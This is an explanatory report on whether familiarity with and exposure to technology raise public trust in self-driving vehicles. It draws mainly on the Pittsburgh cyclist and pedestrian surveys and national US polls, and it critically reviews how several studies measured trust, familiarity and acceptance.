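# Does familiarity with technology raise public trust in self-driving vehicles?

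## What trust, familiarity and exposure mean, and how they are measured

A self-driving vehicle does all of the driving within the area where it operates, without human supervision. One that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi. Passengers, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians all have to decide how far to rely on such vehicles, and researchers have asked them about this for more than a decade. Studies often find that people who know more about the technology, or have had some contact with it, tend to think better of it. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found that US adults with more familiarity and expertise in artificial intelligence (AI) were more likely to support autonomous vehicles than adults with a limited understanding of it.

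Familiarity may build trust, but people who already trust the technology may also seek it out, and a third factor such as age or income could affect both. To weigh these possibilities, it helps to know what researchers asked, since "trust", "familiarity" and even "self-driving" mean different things in different surveys.

### Driver assistance and self-driving vehicles

Many cars have driver assistance, which can steer and brake some of the time while the human driver stays responsible. Researchers usually separate this from self-driving with the six levels (0 to 5) in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. SAE's example of Level 2 is a car that centres itself in its lane while adaptive cruise control keeps a distance to the car ahead. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, says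 the person in the driver's seat of such a car is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". SAE's example of Level 4 is a local driverless taxi, which may have no steering wheel. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

This report uses "self-driving vehicle" to mean a vehicle at Level 4 or 5. It excludes Level 3 because, although the system drives, a human must stay ready to take over when prompted.

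Survey respondents may not have SAE's chart in mind, and researchers do not always follow it. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, use "autonomous vehicle" for both partial and full automation, and they cite evidence that the public is confused about what the vehicles can do. Loose definitions can also affect the data. Hurst and Sintov (2022), in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, counted people as having experience of autonomous vehicles if they had used a fully autonomous vehicle, lane assist, automatic parking or automatic braking. This puts someone who has used automatic braking in the same group as someone who has taken a robotaxi, although SAE's chart places automatic emergency braking at Level 0, which means no driving automation.

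Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, asked separately about experience with driver assistance and about ever having been in an autonomous vehicle. The answer to the second question still depends on what the respondent thinks counts as an autonomous vehicle.

### Trust, perceived safety and acceptance

Research on trust in machines usually starts from a review by Lee and See (2004). *Trust in Automation* defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Beliefs shape this attitude, which shapes intentions, which in turn shape behaviour. For example, you might believe that a robotaxi's sensors work well in the dark, feel confident that it would get you home, plan to book one on Friday, and then book it. The confidence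 is trust, and the booking is what Lee and See call reliance. Any of these steps may fail to lead to the next. A person may trust robotaxis but never take one because none operate nearby.

A rival definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, sits one link further along. They treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The model in *Trust Us* joins the two definitions: people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is the willingness. This seems right, and it explains how somebody can rate a vehicle highly and still decline to put a child in it. The plain version to carry forward is the second one. Trust is willingness to rely on a system when its failure could harm you. (Whether that trust matches what the system can do is a separate matter.)

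Perceived safety is how safe a person feels in or near the vehicle, whatever its crash record. It is close to trust, but people rate the two differently. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) surveyed owners of cars with driver assistance, many of them Tesla drivers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the owners averaged 4.22 for feeling safe most of the time, 3.97 for "I can trust my partly automated car", and 3.86 for entrusting a close relative's safety to it. Perceived safety and trust were strongly correlated across owners, but researchers have not settled which comes first. Nordhoff and colleagues modelled trust as a result of perceived safety, and they cite other researchers who modelled perceived safety as a result of trust.

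Acceptance covers two further things, willingness to use the vehicles and willingness to allow them on the road, and Hurst and Sintov asked about each separately. In the example below, an imaginary cyclist in a city with robotaxis answers a set of questions. Three of the questions come from Hurst and Sintov's survey, and the answers are invented.

| Question | What it measures | Her answer | Her reason |
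|---|---|---|---|
| "I would trust an AV" (1 to 6) | Trust | 5 | She thinks the software is competent |
| How safe do you feel cycling beside one? (1 to 5) | Perceived safety | 2 | There is no driver whose eye she can catch |
| "I intend to use AVs in the future" (1 to 5) | Willingness to ride | 1 | She cycles everywhere |
| Support for "the sale of AVs in the United States" (1 to 6) | Support for allowing them | 6 | Human drivers worry her more |

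Her answers are consistent, but a pollster would count her as an opponent after asking only the third question and as an enthusiast after asking only the fourth. Horowitz and colleagues expected a similar gap in the general public, with more support for the technology as policy than willingness to use it personally, because being asked about personal use makes people think of their own safety. They did find that people were less favourable when the technology affected their own lives.

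### Kinds of exposure

Familiarity is what a person knows, or says they know, about the technology, and exposure is contact with it. Lee and See distinguish three things people can learn about an automated system: what it does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers made it (purpose). People learn mostly about performance from a ride and mostly about process from a technical article, so there is no strong reason to expect both to change trust by the same amount or even in the same direction.

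Researchers have used at least these measures:

- Self-rated knowledge. Ayoub and colleagues asked people to rate theirs from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Feeling well informed may make the vehicles less strange and so raise trust. It may also lower it, if what a person feels well informed about is the crashes.
- Tested knowledge. Hurst and Sintov set eight true-or-false items, such as whether fully autonomous vehicles will rely heavily on GPS. Someone who understands how the system works may see why it copes with most situations, and may also see where it could fail. Knowledge can spoil the magic too. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who scored lower on AI knowledge were typically more open to using AI, although 64% of the 301 people in their online sample had predicted the reverse.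 The link flipped for tasks that do not seem to need distinctly human qualities, and it is not obvious on which side of that line driving falls.
- Attention to news. In a poll cited in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, 57% of those who had heard a lot about autonomous vehicles would ride in one, against 38% of those who had heard a little and 23% of those who had heard nothing. Coverage can make the vehicles seem normal. But a crash is news, and ten thousand dull trips are not.
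- Use of related technology, such as lane keeping or ride-hailing apps. People who already let a hired driver take the wheel have less of a step to take, as Horowitz and colleagues argue. People who drive themselves may prize the control, or may have felt their own car's lane keeping lose the line.
- Sharing the road, as a driver, cyclist or pedestrian. Many uneventful meetings may reassure, and one close pass may undo them.
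- Riding. Passengers can watch the vehicle handle junctions and traffic, which may raise trust, and they also feel every hard brake. Participants in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving* thought that repeated good experiences would build their trust, but a forecast about one's own feelings is weak evidence about what riding does.

### Does contact breed liking or doubt?

Two older ideas from psychology underlie these pairs of reasons. The first is the mere-exposure effect. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude to it, even without a reward or new information. He showed 72 people made-up "Turkish" words on cards, for about two seconds at a time. Each person saw some words once or twice, some 5, 10 or 25 times, and some never. Zajonc then told them that the words were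 adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how positive each word's meaning was. People guessed more positive meanings for words they had seen and pronounced more often, and this held for all twelve words. Zajonc suspected that easier pronunciation might explain the result, so he repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. The effect appeared for all but one of the characters.

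Zajonc randomised exposure because he saw that observation alone can't show whether exposure leads to liking or liking leads to exposure. He wrote that people may like roses because they see so many, or growers may plant many because people like them. Every survey that finds more liking for self-driving vehicles among people who have encountered them has the same problem.

It is doubtful how far the effect carries over to vehicles. Zajonc measured liking for things such as nonsense words, which pose no physical danger. A person can grow used to robotaxis, even fond of them, without becoming more willing to cross the street in front of one. Later experiments suggest that liking tends to rise with repetition only up to a point and then fall.

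The second idea is that people learn what a system does badly through contact with it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers forecasting how well business students would do. They were randomly assigned to watch a statistical model make 15 forecasts and see how far off each one was, to make the forecasts themselves, to do both, or to do neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who thinks little of picking a slow route but loses faith in a satnav that makes the same mistake.

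Similarly, *Less is more* (Norton, Frost and Ariely, 2007) reported that learning more about another person leads people, on average, to like that person less, but other psychologists have since disputed this finding.

These experiments on algorithms are closer to the case of vehicles than Zajonc's experiments with words are, because people had something to lose by relying on the model. One large difference is that every forecast was printed with its error beside it, while a passenger may finish a whole ride without noticing a mistake, either because the vehicle made none or because an untrained eye would miss it. If so, riding would reassure people through repetition while showing them few mistakes, and the two ideas would predict different results for different kinds of contact.

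### Rating scales

Most of the evidence consists of ratings that people gave on a scale, and the number of options differs between studies. Horowitz and colleagues offered four options, and Nordhoff and colleagues offered five. Hurst and Sintov used six for trust, which leaves no neutral middle, and Ayoub and colleagues used seven. One point is a third of the range on a 1-to-4 scale but a sixth of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a one-point difference.

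For a single person on a five-point scale, one point is the step from "neutral" to "agree". A group's average rises by one point if everyone moves up a step, but also if a quarter of the group moves from 1 to 5 and nobody else changes. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, owners rated whether they could trust their car; the average was 3.97, and 77% agreed or strongly agreed. They also rated whether they were sometimes unwilling to hand over control to it; the average was 2.86, and 41% agreed. A difference of about one point in the average went with a large difference in agreement, 36 percentage points.

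The 2.86 looks like indifference, and it is not. Only 14% chose "neutral"; the rest had split into two camps of similar size.

The direction of a scale also affects how to read a result. In one of their surveys, Hurst and Sintov had people rate their own knowledge from 1 (extremely knowledgeable) to 5 (not at all knowledgeable). Knowledge had a negative coefficient for willingness to use self-driving vehicles, −0.39 before they took trust into account. Because low scores meant more knowledge, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable were more willing to use the vehicles.

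### Three study designs

A cross-sectional survey questions each person once, so it can show how trust differs between people but not how a person's trust changes. A panel study questions the same people again later, so it can show whose trust changed after, say, a first ride. Horowitz and colleagues questioned 1,000 Americans in 2018 and a separate 1,000 in 2020. Because the two samples were made up of different people, the surveys can reveal a shift in public opinion but not whose opinions changed.

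In a randomised experiment, researchers assign exposure by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them is probably due to the exposure. Hurst and Sintov randomly assigned people to read messages about an autonomous vehicle or its maker. Support for the vehicles averaged 4.02 on a six-point scale among readers whose message described good intentions and openness, and 3.77 among readers whose message described a lack of them. Researchers can randomly assign messages and, with some effort, rides, but it would be much harder to randomly assign people to live in a city where robotaxis operate.

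## The Pittsburgh surveys of cyclists and pedestrians

In September 2016, Uber began testing automated cars in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, where cyclists and pedestrians were among the first in the world to share the road with them. Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), a nonprofit that campaigns for both groups, surveyed local cyclists and pedestrians in early 2017 and again two years later. Several research teams have since reanalysed the answers, and they mostly report that people who had encountered the cars, or who knew more about the technology, viewed it more favourably.

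An employee sat at the wheel of each car, ready to take over, so the cars were not yet strictly self-driving. BikePGH noted that a bystander could not tell whether the software or the employee was driving. A cyclist who remembers a self-driving car leaving plenty of room as it passed may therefore be remembering the employee's driving.

### Who answered, and what BikePGH asked

BikePGH ran the first survey in two rounds (BikePGH, *AV Survey Results 2017*, 2017). It first emailed 2,900 donor-members, of whom 321 (11%) responded. It then opened the survey to everyone and promoted it on its website, on social media and through a few news articles, which brought in 798 more responses, for a total of 1,119. For the second survey, it again used its website, email list and news articles, and 795 people responded (BikePGH, *AV Survey Results 2019*, 2019). Nearly half said they were members.

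This is convenience sampling, in which the researcher surveys whoever is easy to reach and willing to answer. Drawing people at random from a list of residents would instead give a sample that resembles the city, apart from chance differences and non-response. A larger convenience sample has less random noise but is no more representative, because the same sorts of people keep volunteering. The Pittsburgh volunteers were well informed. In 2019, 73% said they followed news about self-driving vehicles to a moderate or large extent, and only 9% said they were not at all familiar with the technology. About 94% had a car in the household, and fewer than 5% were under 25.

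A sample like this can also distort the link between familiarity and opinion. Among residents who know nothing about the cars, those who find them alarming have more reason to fill in a survey than those who don't mind them. If many of the unfamiliar respondents took part because they were alarmed, the survey would make unfamiliar people look more worried than they are in the city at large.

The questions relevant here covered:

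- familiarity with the technology behind self-driving vehicles, from "not familiar at all" to "extremely familiar"
- attention to the subject in the news
- whether the person had shared the road with one of the cars, asked separately for cycling and for walking
- how safe the person felt sharing the road with the cars and, separately, with human drivers
- whether the technology would reduce traffic injuries and deaths
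- whether the person approved of Pittsburgh as a "proving ground", meaning a place to test the cars on public streets
- which rules the testing companies should have to follow.

The fourth question measures perceived safety, and the one about the proving ground measures acceptance. None of the questions is directly about trust. *Applying Machine Learning to Explore Feelings about Sharing the Road* (Asadi-Shekari, Saadi and Cools, 2022) also points out that an interest group wrote the questions, which may have biased them.

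### What changed between 2017 and 2019

Contact with the cars became much more common between the two surveys, and so did interest in them.

| Share of respondents who... | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| had shared the road with one while cycling | 35% | 53% |
| had met one while walking | 46% | 61% |
| followed the subject in the news to a moderate or large extent | 59% | 73% |

Opinions changed much less. In both years, respondents felt somewhat safer sharing the road with the test cars than with human drivers, and BikePGH found a slight shift in the cars' favour by 2019. Approval of the proving ground did not change significantly. In 2019, about 70% approved and 19% disapproved.

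If meeting the cars made people much more willing to have them around, approval should have risen noticeably between the 2017 and 2019 surveys, as the share of cyclists who had met one rose by 18 points. But an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona between the surveys, which could have cancelled out a gain. The samples also differed. Donor-members gave 29% of the answers in 2017, while members gave nearly half in 2019. Members had been the more favourable group in 2017, so the average could have risen without anybody changing their mind. BikePGH did not track the same people across the surveys, so there is no way to check.

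In written comments from 2017, many respondents described the cars as cautious and predictable, and noted that they kept to the speed limit and used their turn signals. Others found the caution disorienting because they were used to judging what an aggressive driver would do. Several pedestrians wrote that a car had not stopped for them at a crosswalk, and some cyclists wrote that a car had passed closer than the four feet Pennsylvania law requires. One cyclist reported that a car had passed at full speed in the same lane and hit them with its side mirror, but Uber denied this.

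By 2019 respondents usually described their encounters with the cars as "unremarkable", and they rarely complained about close passes. People seem to have been getting used to the cars, although BikePGH also suggested that the technology or the safety drivers had improved. Cyclists' own behaviour may also partly explain the uneventful encounters, since several said they rode extra carefully around the cars. Others admitted to testing how the cars would respond to them.

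Through repeated contact, some riders also learned of a weakness in the self-driving cars that they would have had no reason to notice if they had met the cars only on ordinary streets. On Railroad Street, tracks cross the road at a sharp angle, and cyclists have to swing out and cross them at nearly a right angle to avoid falling. Local drivers tend to hang back when they see a cyclist's front wheel turn. A few cyclists said that cars from Argo AI, the company whose vehicles they met most after Uber suspended testing, did not leave them room to do this.

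StateScoop's *Pedestrian survey finds ‘surprising’ acceptance of self-driving vehicles* compared the 2017 results with a poll by the motoring organisation AAA, in which more than 75% of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the whole difference should not be credited to Pittsburgh's experience with the cars. AAA asked drivers across the country about riding in a self-driving car, while BikePGH asked people outside the car about sharing the road with one, and many of them were fed up with human drivers. BikePGH thought its results might reflect criticism of local drivers more than approval of the software.

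### After the death in Tempe

In March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was on foot with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her. The 2019 survey asked whether her death and its aftermath had changed people's opinion about sharing the road with self-driving vehicles. About 60% said it had not, 37% said it had made their opinion more negative, and nearly 3% said it had made their opinion more positive.

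Many of the comments expressed anger at Uber. Respondents objected to how the company had tested its cars and handled the death, and several said their view of the technology had not changed. This matters for interpreting "trust" in the rest of the evidence, since a person can lose trust in a company while still expecting self-driving vehicles to make streets safer. In the same survey, 72% thought the vehicles would improve street safety and 15% thought they would make it worse.

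The 37% is the share of people who say their views changed, and some of them may have already disliked the cars and named the death as a reason.

### Do people who have met the cars think better of them?

In 2017, BikePGH compared people who had cycled near self-driving cars with people who had not. Among its donor-members, about 10% of each group disapproved of using Pittsburgh's streets as a proving ground for the cars. Among the public, 16% of those with experience disapproved, compared with about 20% of those without. BikePGH concluded that more experience makes people more likely to accept the cars.

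A gap of four percentage points is weak evidence for that conclusion. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size if about a third of the public respondents had cycled near a self-driving car, as in the whole sample. Members showed no gap, and disapproval differed more between members and the public than between people who had encountered a self-driving car and those who had not.

In *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019) measured how much people expected self-driving vehicles to improve safety. Respondents who had interacted with the vehicles expected significantly more benefit than those who had not, and the result was similar for pedestrians and cyclists. Penmetsa and colleagues inferred that attitudes will probably become more positive as more people encounter the vehicles, and recommended that lawmakers allow more testing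 on public roads to make this possible.

The recommendation assumes that contact is the cause, which a single round of answers cannot establish. A cyclist who meets a test car learns how one car behaved on one street, which is very little evidence of whether the technology will reduce deaths. An enthusiast, though, would probably already think highly of the safety benefits and also recognise a test car. BikePGH was still asking in 2019 for rules to make the cars easy to identify, so some respondents had probably met one without knowing it.

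Rahman, Dey and colleagues (2023) addressed the question more directly in *Factors influencing safety perceptions of sharing roadways with autonomous vehicles*, analysing how safe people felt using answers from both years. They compared groups using non-parametric tests, which rely on the order of the ratings and do not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They then examined several factors together using an ordered probit model, which also avoids that assumption.

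The model supposes that each person has an underlying feeling of safety that can take any value:

feeling = b₁ × (first factor) + b₂ × (second factor) + … + random variation

The random part follows a bell curve. Cut-off points divide the range of feeling into the ratings people can choose, and the computer estimates these cut-offs along with the weights b₁, b₂ and so on. In an invented example, the cut-off between ratings of 3 and 4 is at 0, and a cyclist who has never encountered a self-driving car has a predicted feeling of −0.2. The bell curve gives her a 42% chance of choosing 4 or 5. If having encountered one adds 0.4, her predicted feeling becomes 0.2 and the chance rises to 58%.

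Rahman and colleagues found that people with more exposure to the cars felt safer around them. People who wanted stricter regulation felt less safe, and people whose opinion had not worsened after the death in Arizona felt safer. This is the best Pittsburgh evidence for a link between exposure and perceived safety, because it uses both surveys and a suitable method. However, the link is between answers that people gave at one sitting. The views on regulation and the Arizona death are also opinions about the technology, and they may result from how safe a person feels as easily as they may cause it.

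Asadi-Shekari and colleagues examined which of the 2019 answers best predicted whether a person fully approved of testing on public streets, as about 47% did. They trained two kinds of machine-learning model, each combining many decision trees, and ranked the survey questions by how much they contributed to the predictions. The better model classified 80% of people correctly using only four questions. Guessing "does not fully approve" every time would have been right for about 53%. The four questions were about the expected effect on injuries and deaths, how safe the person felt sharing the road, whether the Tempe death had changed their opinion, and whether they wanted a 25 mph limit for cars in autonomous mode.

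They then built a single decision tree from these four, which works roughly as follows:

1. If a person thinks the technology will make injuries and deaths significantly better, predict approval.
2. Otherwise, if the Tempe death changed the person's opinion, predict no approval.
3. Otherwise, if the person does not support the 25 mph limit, predict approval.
4. If the person does support the limit, predict approval only if they feel very safe sharing the road.

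Familiarity with the technology, attention to the news and having shared the road with the cars did not rank in the top four. Familiarity could still matter despite its low ranking. If it leads people to expect fewer deaths, and that expectation leads them to approve of testing, then adding familiarity to a model that already includes the expectation would barely improve its predictions. The ranking does suggest that two people with the same views on safety will probably agree about testing, even if one knows much more about the technology.

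These papers all draw on the same two sets of survey answers, so they do not replicate one another. *What influences vulnerable road users' perceptions of autonomous vehicles?* (Xing, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares the two surveys and uses the same answers. If BikePGH's recruitment made the link between exposure and opinion look stronger than it is, every reanalysis has the same error.

### Familiarity and perceived safety in 2019

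*Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) has the clearest figures on familiarity, but it describes its data incorrectly in several places. Bedekar writes that the Pittsburgh Department of Transportation surveyed more than 1,200 people from March to June 2021. The catalogue entry that the paper cites names BikePGH as the publisher and describes only the surveys of 2017 and 2019. The entry lists February 2021 as the date the data were last modified, which may be where Bedekar got the year. The original data page, BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, lists the period covered as February 2017 to February 2019.

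Bedekar's data appear to come from the 2019 survey. The table of safety scores adds up to 787 people, just under the 795 who responded that year, and the query behind it left out anyone without a safety score. Of these 787, 21% were extremely familiar with the technology, 32% mostly, 38% or 39% somewhat, and 9% not at all. BikePGH published almost exactly the same shares for 2019.

Bedekar also reports that the sample was 46% male and 52% female, and that men were more familiar with technology than women. Asadi-Shekari and colleagues note that the BikePGH survey did not collect gender, so these claims cannot come from this dataset and are best ignored. The table itself seems to count the 2019 answers correctly. It gives average ratings of perceived safety, on a scale from 1 to 5, split by familiarity and by car ownership, which in BikePGH's survey meant having a car in the household. The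 last column below pools the groups.

| Familiarity with the technology | Car in household: mean (people) | No car: mean (people) | Everyone: mean (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.83 (66) | 3.00 (2) | 2.84 (68) |
| Somewhat | 3.55 (284) | 3.18 (17) | 3.52 (303) |
| Mostly | 3.94 (237) | 3.00 (17) | 3.87 (254) |
| Extremely | 4.02 (153) | 4.38 (8) | 4.02 (162) |

Pooling weights each group's average by the number of people in the group. Among the extremely familiar, 153 people with an average of 4.02 contribute 615 points, and 8 people with an average of 4.375 contribute 35. One more person, who did not answer the question about cars, gave a rating of 1. The total is 651 points from 162 people, an average of 4.02. Two others who skipped the car question are among the somewhat familiar. Averaging the three group averages without weighting them would give 3.13, because one person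 would count as much as 153.

The most familiar group felt safer than the least familiar by 1.18 points, which is large on a scale with a range of four. More than half of that difference, 0.69 points, lies between people who were "not at all" familiar with the technology and those who were "somewhat" familiar. The next step adds 0.35, and the last adds only 0.14.

Bedekar does not give the spread of ratings within each group, but the paper's regression, which predicts people's ratings from their other answers, has a mean squared error of 1.227, or a typical error of about 1.1 points. If ratings within each group vary by about as much, the first two steps are too large to be due to chance, but the last one could be. These data give no good reason to think that extremely familiar people feel safer than mostly familiar ones.

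Age explains at most part of the pattern. Younger people tended to feel safer and, according to Bedekar, were also more familiar with the technology. But average ratings ranged only from 3.49 among people aged 55 to 64 to 4.09 among those aged 18 to 24. Even if everyone in the least familiar group were 55 to 64 and everyone in the most familiar group were 18 to 24, age would account for a gap of 0.60, about half the gap in the table. Other differences between the groups, such as a general enthusiasm for new technology, could account for the rest.

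The column for people without a car covers too few people to support any conclusions. It has 44 people, in cells of 2, 17, 17 and 8. The average of 3.00 in the top cell comes from one person who answered 5 and another who answered 1. In the bottom cell, one person aged 55 to 64 answered 2, and without that person the average would rise from 4.38 to 4.71. Bedekar nevertheless splits these 44 people into still smaller cells, many containing one person, and draws conclusions about how age and familiarity interact among people without cars. The paper also states that car owners gave higher safety ratings at most levels of familiarity, but they did so at only two of the four.

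The survey asked about familiarity with the technology behind self-driving vehicles, but Bedekar often treats the answers as a measure of general "technological literacy" and uses them to recommend public education in technology. Somebody can be good with computers and know nothing about how a car detects a cyclist. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, so the answers can't be used to distinguish people who understand the technology from people who only think they do.

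Bedekar reports that people felt most comfortable where there was infrastructure for both cyclists and pedestrians, based on a chart with labels such as "Yes + Yes" and "Not sure + No". However, the 2019 questions listed by Asadi-Shekari and colleagues include none on infrastructure. They do include two on whether respondents had shared the road with self-driving cars while cycling and while walking, and the chart's labels would fit those. If the chart shows answers to those two questions, the people who felt most comfortable were those who had encountered the cars both as cyclists and as pedestrians, which would agree with Rahman and colleagues.

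### News and trip data

Bedekar also reports, as a sign of trust, that people who followed the news about self-driving vehicles to a moderate or large extent were more likely to answer "yes" to a question about sharing trip data. People who followed it little or not at all more often answered "no" or "not sure". Bedekar takes this to mean that informed people are more willing to share their own trip data, and that raising awareness could therefore build trust.

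According to BikePGH, the survey asked whether self-driving vehicle companies should have to share non-personal data with the authorities, such as the number of trips, pickup and drop-off locations, and miles driven. Respondents who said "yes" were supporting oversight of the companies, and none of their own data was at stake.

That answer doesn't clearly indicate either trust or distrust. Someone who distrusts the companies has an obvious reason to want their data disclosed, but someone who trusts them may also want this because they expect the data to look good. Respondents overwhelmingly supported this rule and two others on reporting, and many thought disclosure was little to ask of companies that use the city's streets for free. People who follow a subject are also more likely to have an opinion about how to regulate it, which could by itself explain why fewer of them chose "not sure".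 If anything, support for regulation may indicate unease, since Rahman and colleagues found that respondents who favored stricter regulation of the cars felt less safe beside them.

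## Technical knowledge and experience with related technology

The Pittsburgh respondents were volunteers who judged their own familiarity. Horowitz and colleagues addressed the first problem by surveying representative samples of US adults in 2018 and 2020. They partly addressed the second in 2020 by testing what people knew about AI as well as asking whether they used it. In both years, they asked people to imagine self-driving cars and trucks that needed little or no human input, and to rate their support for them from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Average support was just below the midpoint of 2.5 in both years, at 2.35 in 2018 and 2.41 in 2020, and a change that small could be due to chance.

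### Using AI and understanding it

In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues gave each person a familiarity score from 0 to 5. People earned one point each for using AI at home, using it at work, and letting it choose their music or films, as on Netflix. They could earn two more points by answering two multiple-choice questions correctly. In one, they had to pick the false statement from a list of four about AI ("Machine learning is not a type of AI"). In the other, they had to pick which of four methods is not an example of supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Many people who use AI every day have never heard of the correct answer, principal component analysis.

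Most scores were low, with 648 of the 1,000 people scoring 0 or 1 and only 46 scoring 4 or 5. Luck also affected the scores, since someone who used no AI and guessed both quiz answers had a 44% chance of scoring at least 1.

Horowitz and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much support for self-driving vehicles and three other uses of AI differs with one factor while holding others constant, including age, sex, education and party. The table gives the differences in points on the four-point scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences (chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time).

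| Difference in support for each... | Vehicles | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| point on the familiarity score | +0.09* | +0.10* | +0.06* | −0.01 |
| place where the person uses AI (home, work) | +0.16* | +0.20* | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| "yes" to AI choosing music or films | +0.20* | +0.20* | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| correct quiz answer | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.14* |
| step up in how often the person used ride-hailing | +0.19* | +0.09* | +0.09 | +0.15* |

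Horowitz and colleagues report that moving from low to high familiarity raised support for self-driving vehicles by 9%. This appears to be the 0.09 in the table, which is the difference for a single point of familiarity. Over the whole range, from 0 to 5, the model predicts a difference of 0.47 points, or about 15% of the distance between the lowest and highest ratings. Men were 0.42 points more supportive than women, which is a similar difference. But only three people scored 5 for familiarity. Between scores of 0 and 3, which cover nearly everyone, the predicted difference is 0.28 points.

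People who used AI at home or at work, or who let it pick their films, were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, but correct answers on a two-question knowledge quiz were not clearly linked to support. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the quiz was too hard. If most people guessed, their scores would be largely noise, which would hide a real link. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because answers to the same questions predicted opposition to autonomous weapons. The estimate for vehicles is also fairly precise, and a correct answer probably goes with no more than about 0.11 points of extra support.

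The questions about use also have a weakness, because the answers partly reflect how comfortable people are with calling themselves AI users. Netflix uses an algorithm to recommend films to its subscribers, for example, so a subscriber who denies using AI to choose films either hasn't noticed or wouldn't put it that way. People who are comfortable calling themselves AI users may well be comfortable with self-driving cars for the same reason.

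### Ride-hailing and delegation

Horowitz and colleagues also tested an idea they call delegation, that people who already ride with hired drivers will more easily accept self-driving vehicles. They asked how often people had used ride-hailing apps before the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Ride-hailing before the pandemic | People | Support self-driving vehicles | Would ride in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 564 | 42% | 32% |
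| A few times a year | 234 | 63% | 50% |
| A few times a month | 89 | 67% | 58% |
| A few times a week | 33 | 64% | 64% |
| Almost every day or more | 13 | 62% | 85% |

The gap between people who have never used ride-hailing apps and everyone else is large, and it remains after adjusting for age, education and the other factors. However, the regression leaves out income, which could explain part of the gap because ride-hailing costs money.

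Support is 21 points higher among people who hail cars a few times a year than among those who never do, but it stays flat among more frequent riders. If experience of being driven made people more supportive, support should have kept rising with more rides. Willingness to ride does keep rising, but people who hail cars several times a week also have the most use for a robotaxi.

The bottom row of the regression table shows that people who used ride-hailing more often were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, by 0.15 points per step in frequency, nearly as much as for vehicles. This is a bigger problem for the delegation explanation, because riding in an Uber doesn't prepare people to let a machine decide whether to fire. It seems more likely that people who used ride-hailing more often in 2020 were more open to new technology in general.

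Two other comparisons provided little evidence that people are more open to automation when they already rely on others for the task. The 123 people without a driving licence must let somebody else drive, many of them probably for reasons unrelated to enthusiasm for technology. Their support averaged 2.52, against 2.37 for licence holders, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this small. Horowitz and colleagues also predicted more support for autonomous surgery than for vehicles, since nobody operates on themselves, but in 2020 the averages were 2.37 for surgery and 2.41 for vehicles. They suggest that surgery is a rare and forced choice, whereas people can decide about each car journey separately. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

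### Other automated systems

Familiarity with AI predicts support for its use in vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not in weapons. This suggests that familiarity does not make people trust automated systems in general.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the public knows AI weapons from films and campaigns and has never used them. But few people have run an automated cyber defence either, and familiarity predicted support for that. The weapons' purpose is probably the better explanation. A person can understand how a system picks its targets, expect it to work, and object to it for that reason. People who answered more quiz questions correctly were less supportive of AI weapons, and Horowitz and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which AI researchers also opposed them.

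The link between familiarity and trust in self-driving vehicles therefore depends partly on most people seeing the vehicles' purpose as harmless or useful. It might be weaker among people who see the vehicles mainly as a threat to driving jobs.

### The peak at "a bit"

In *Exploring the Correlation Between Preexisting Knowledge and Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars*, Othman (2023) reported that people who said they knew a lot about self-driving vehicles were warier of them than people who said they knew a little. If this pattern holds, a straight line poorly describes the link between knowledge and trust. Othman surveyed 2,447 US residents between August 2022 and January 2023, asking whether they knew about self-driving vehicles and, if so, whether they knew "a bit" or "a lot". All respondents then rated their interest, trust and concern from 1 to 5. Othman treats interest as willingness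 to use the vehicles.

People who knew a bit were the most interested and trusting, and the least concerned. In the Pacific states, for example, average interest was 1.80 among people who knew nothing, 2.81 among those who knew a bit and 1.34 among those who knew a lot. Average trust in the same three groups was 2.00, 3.48 and 2.47. People who knew a lot were less interested than people who knew a bit in all nine regions of the country, and less trusting in eight.

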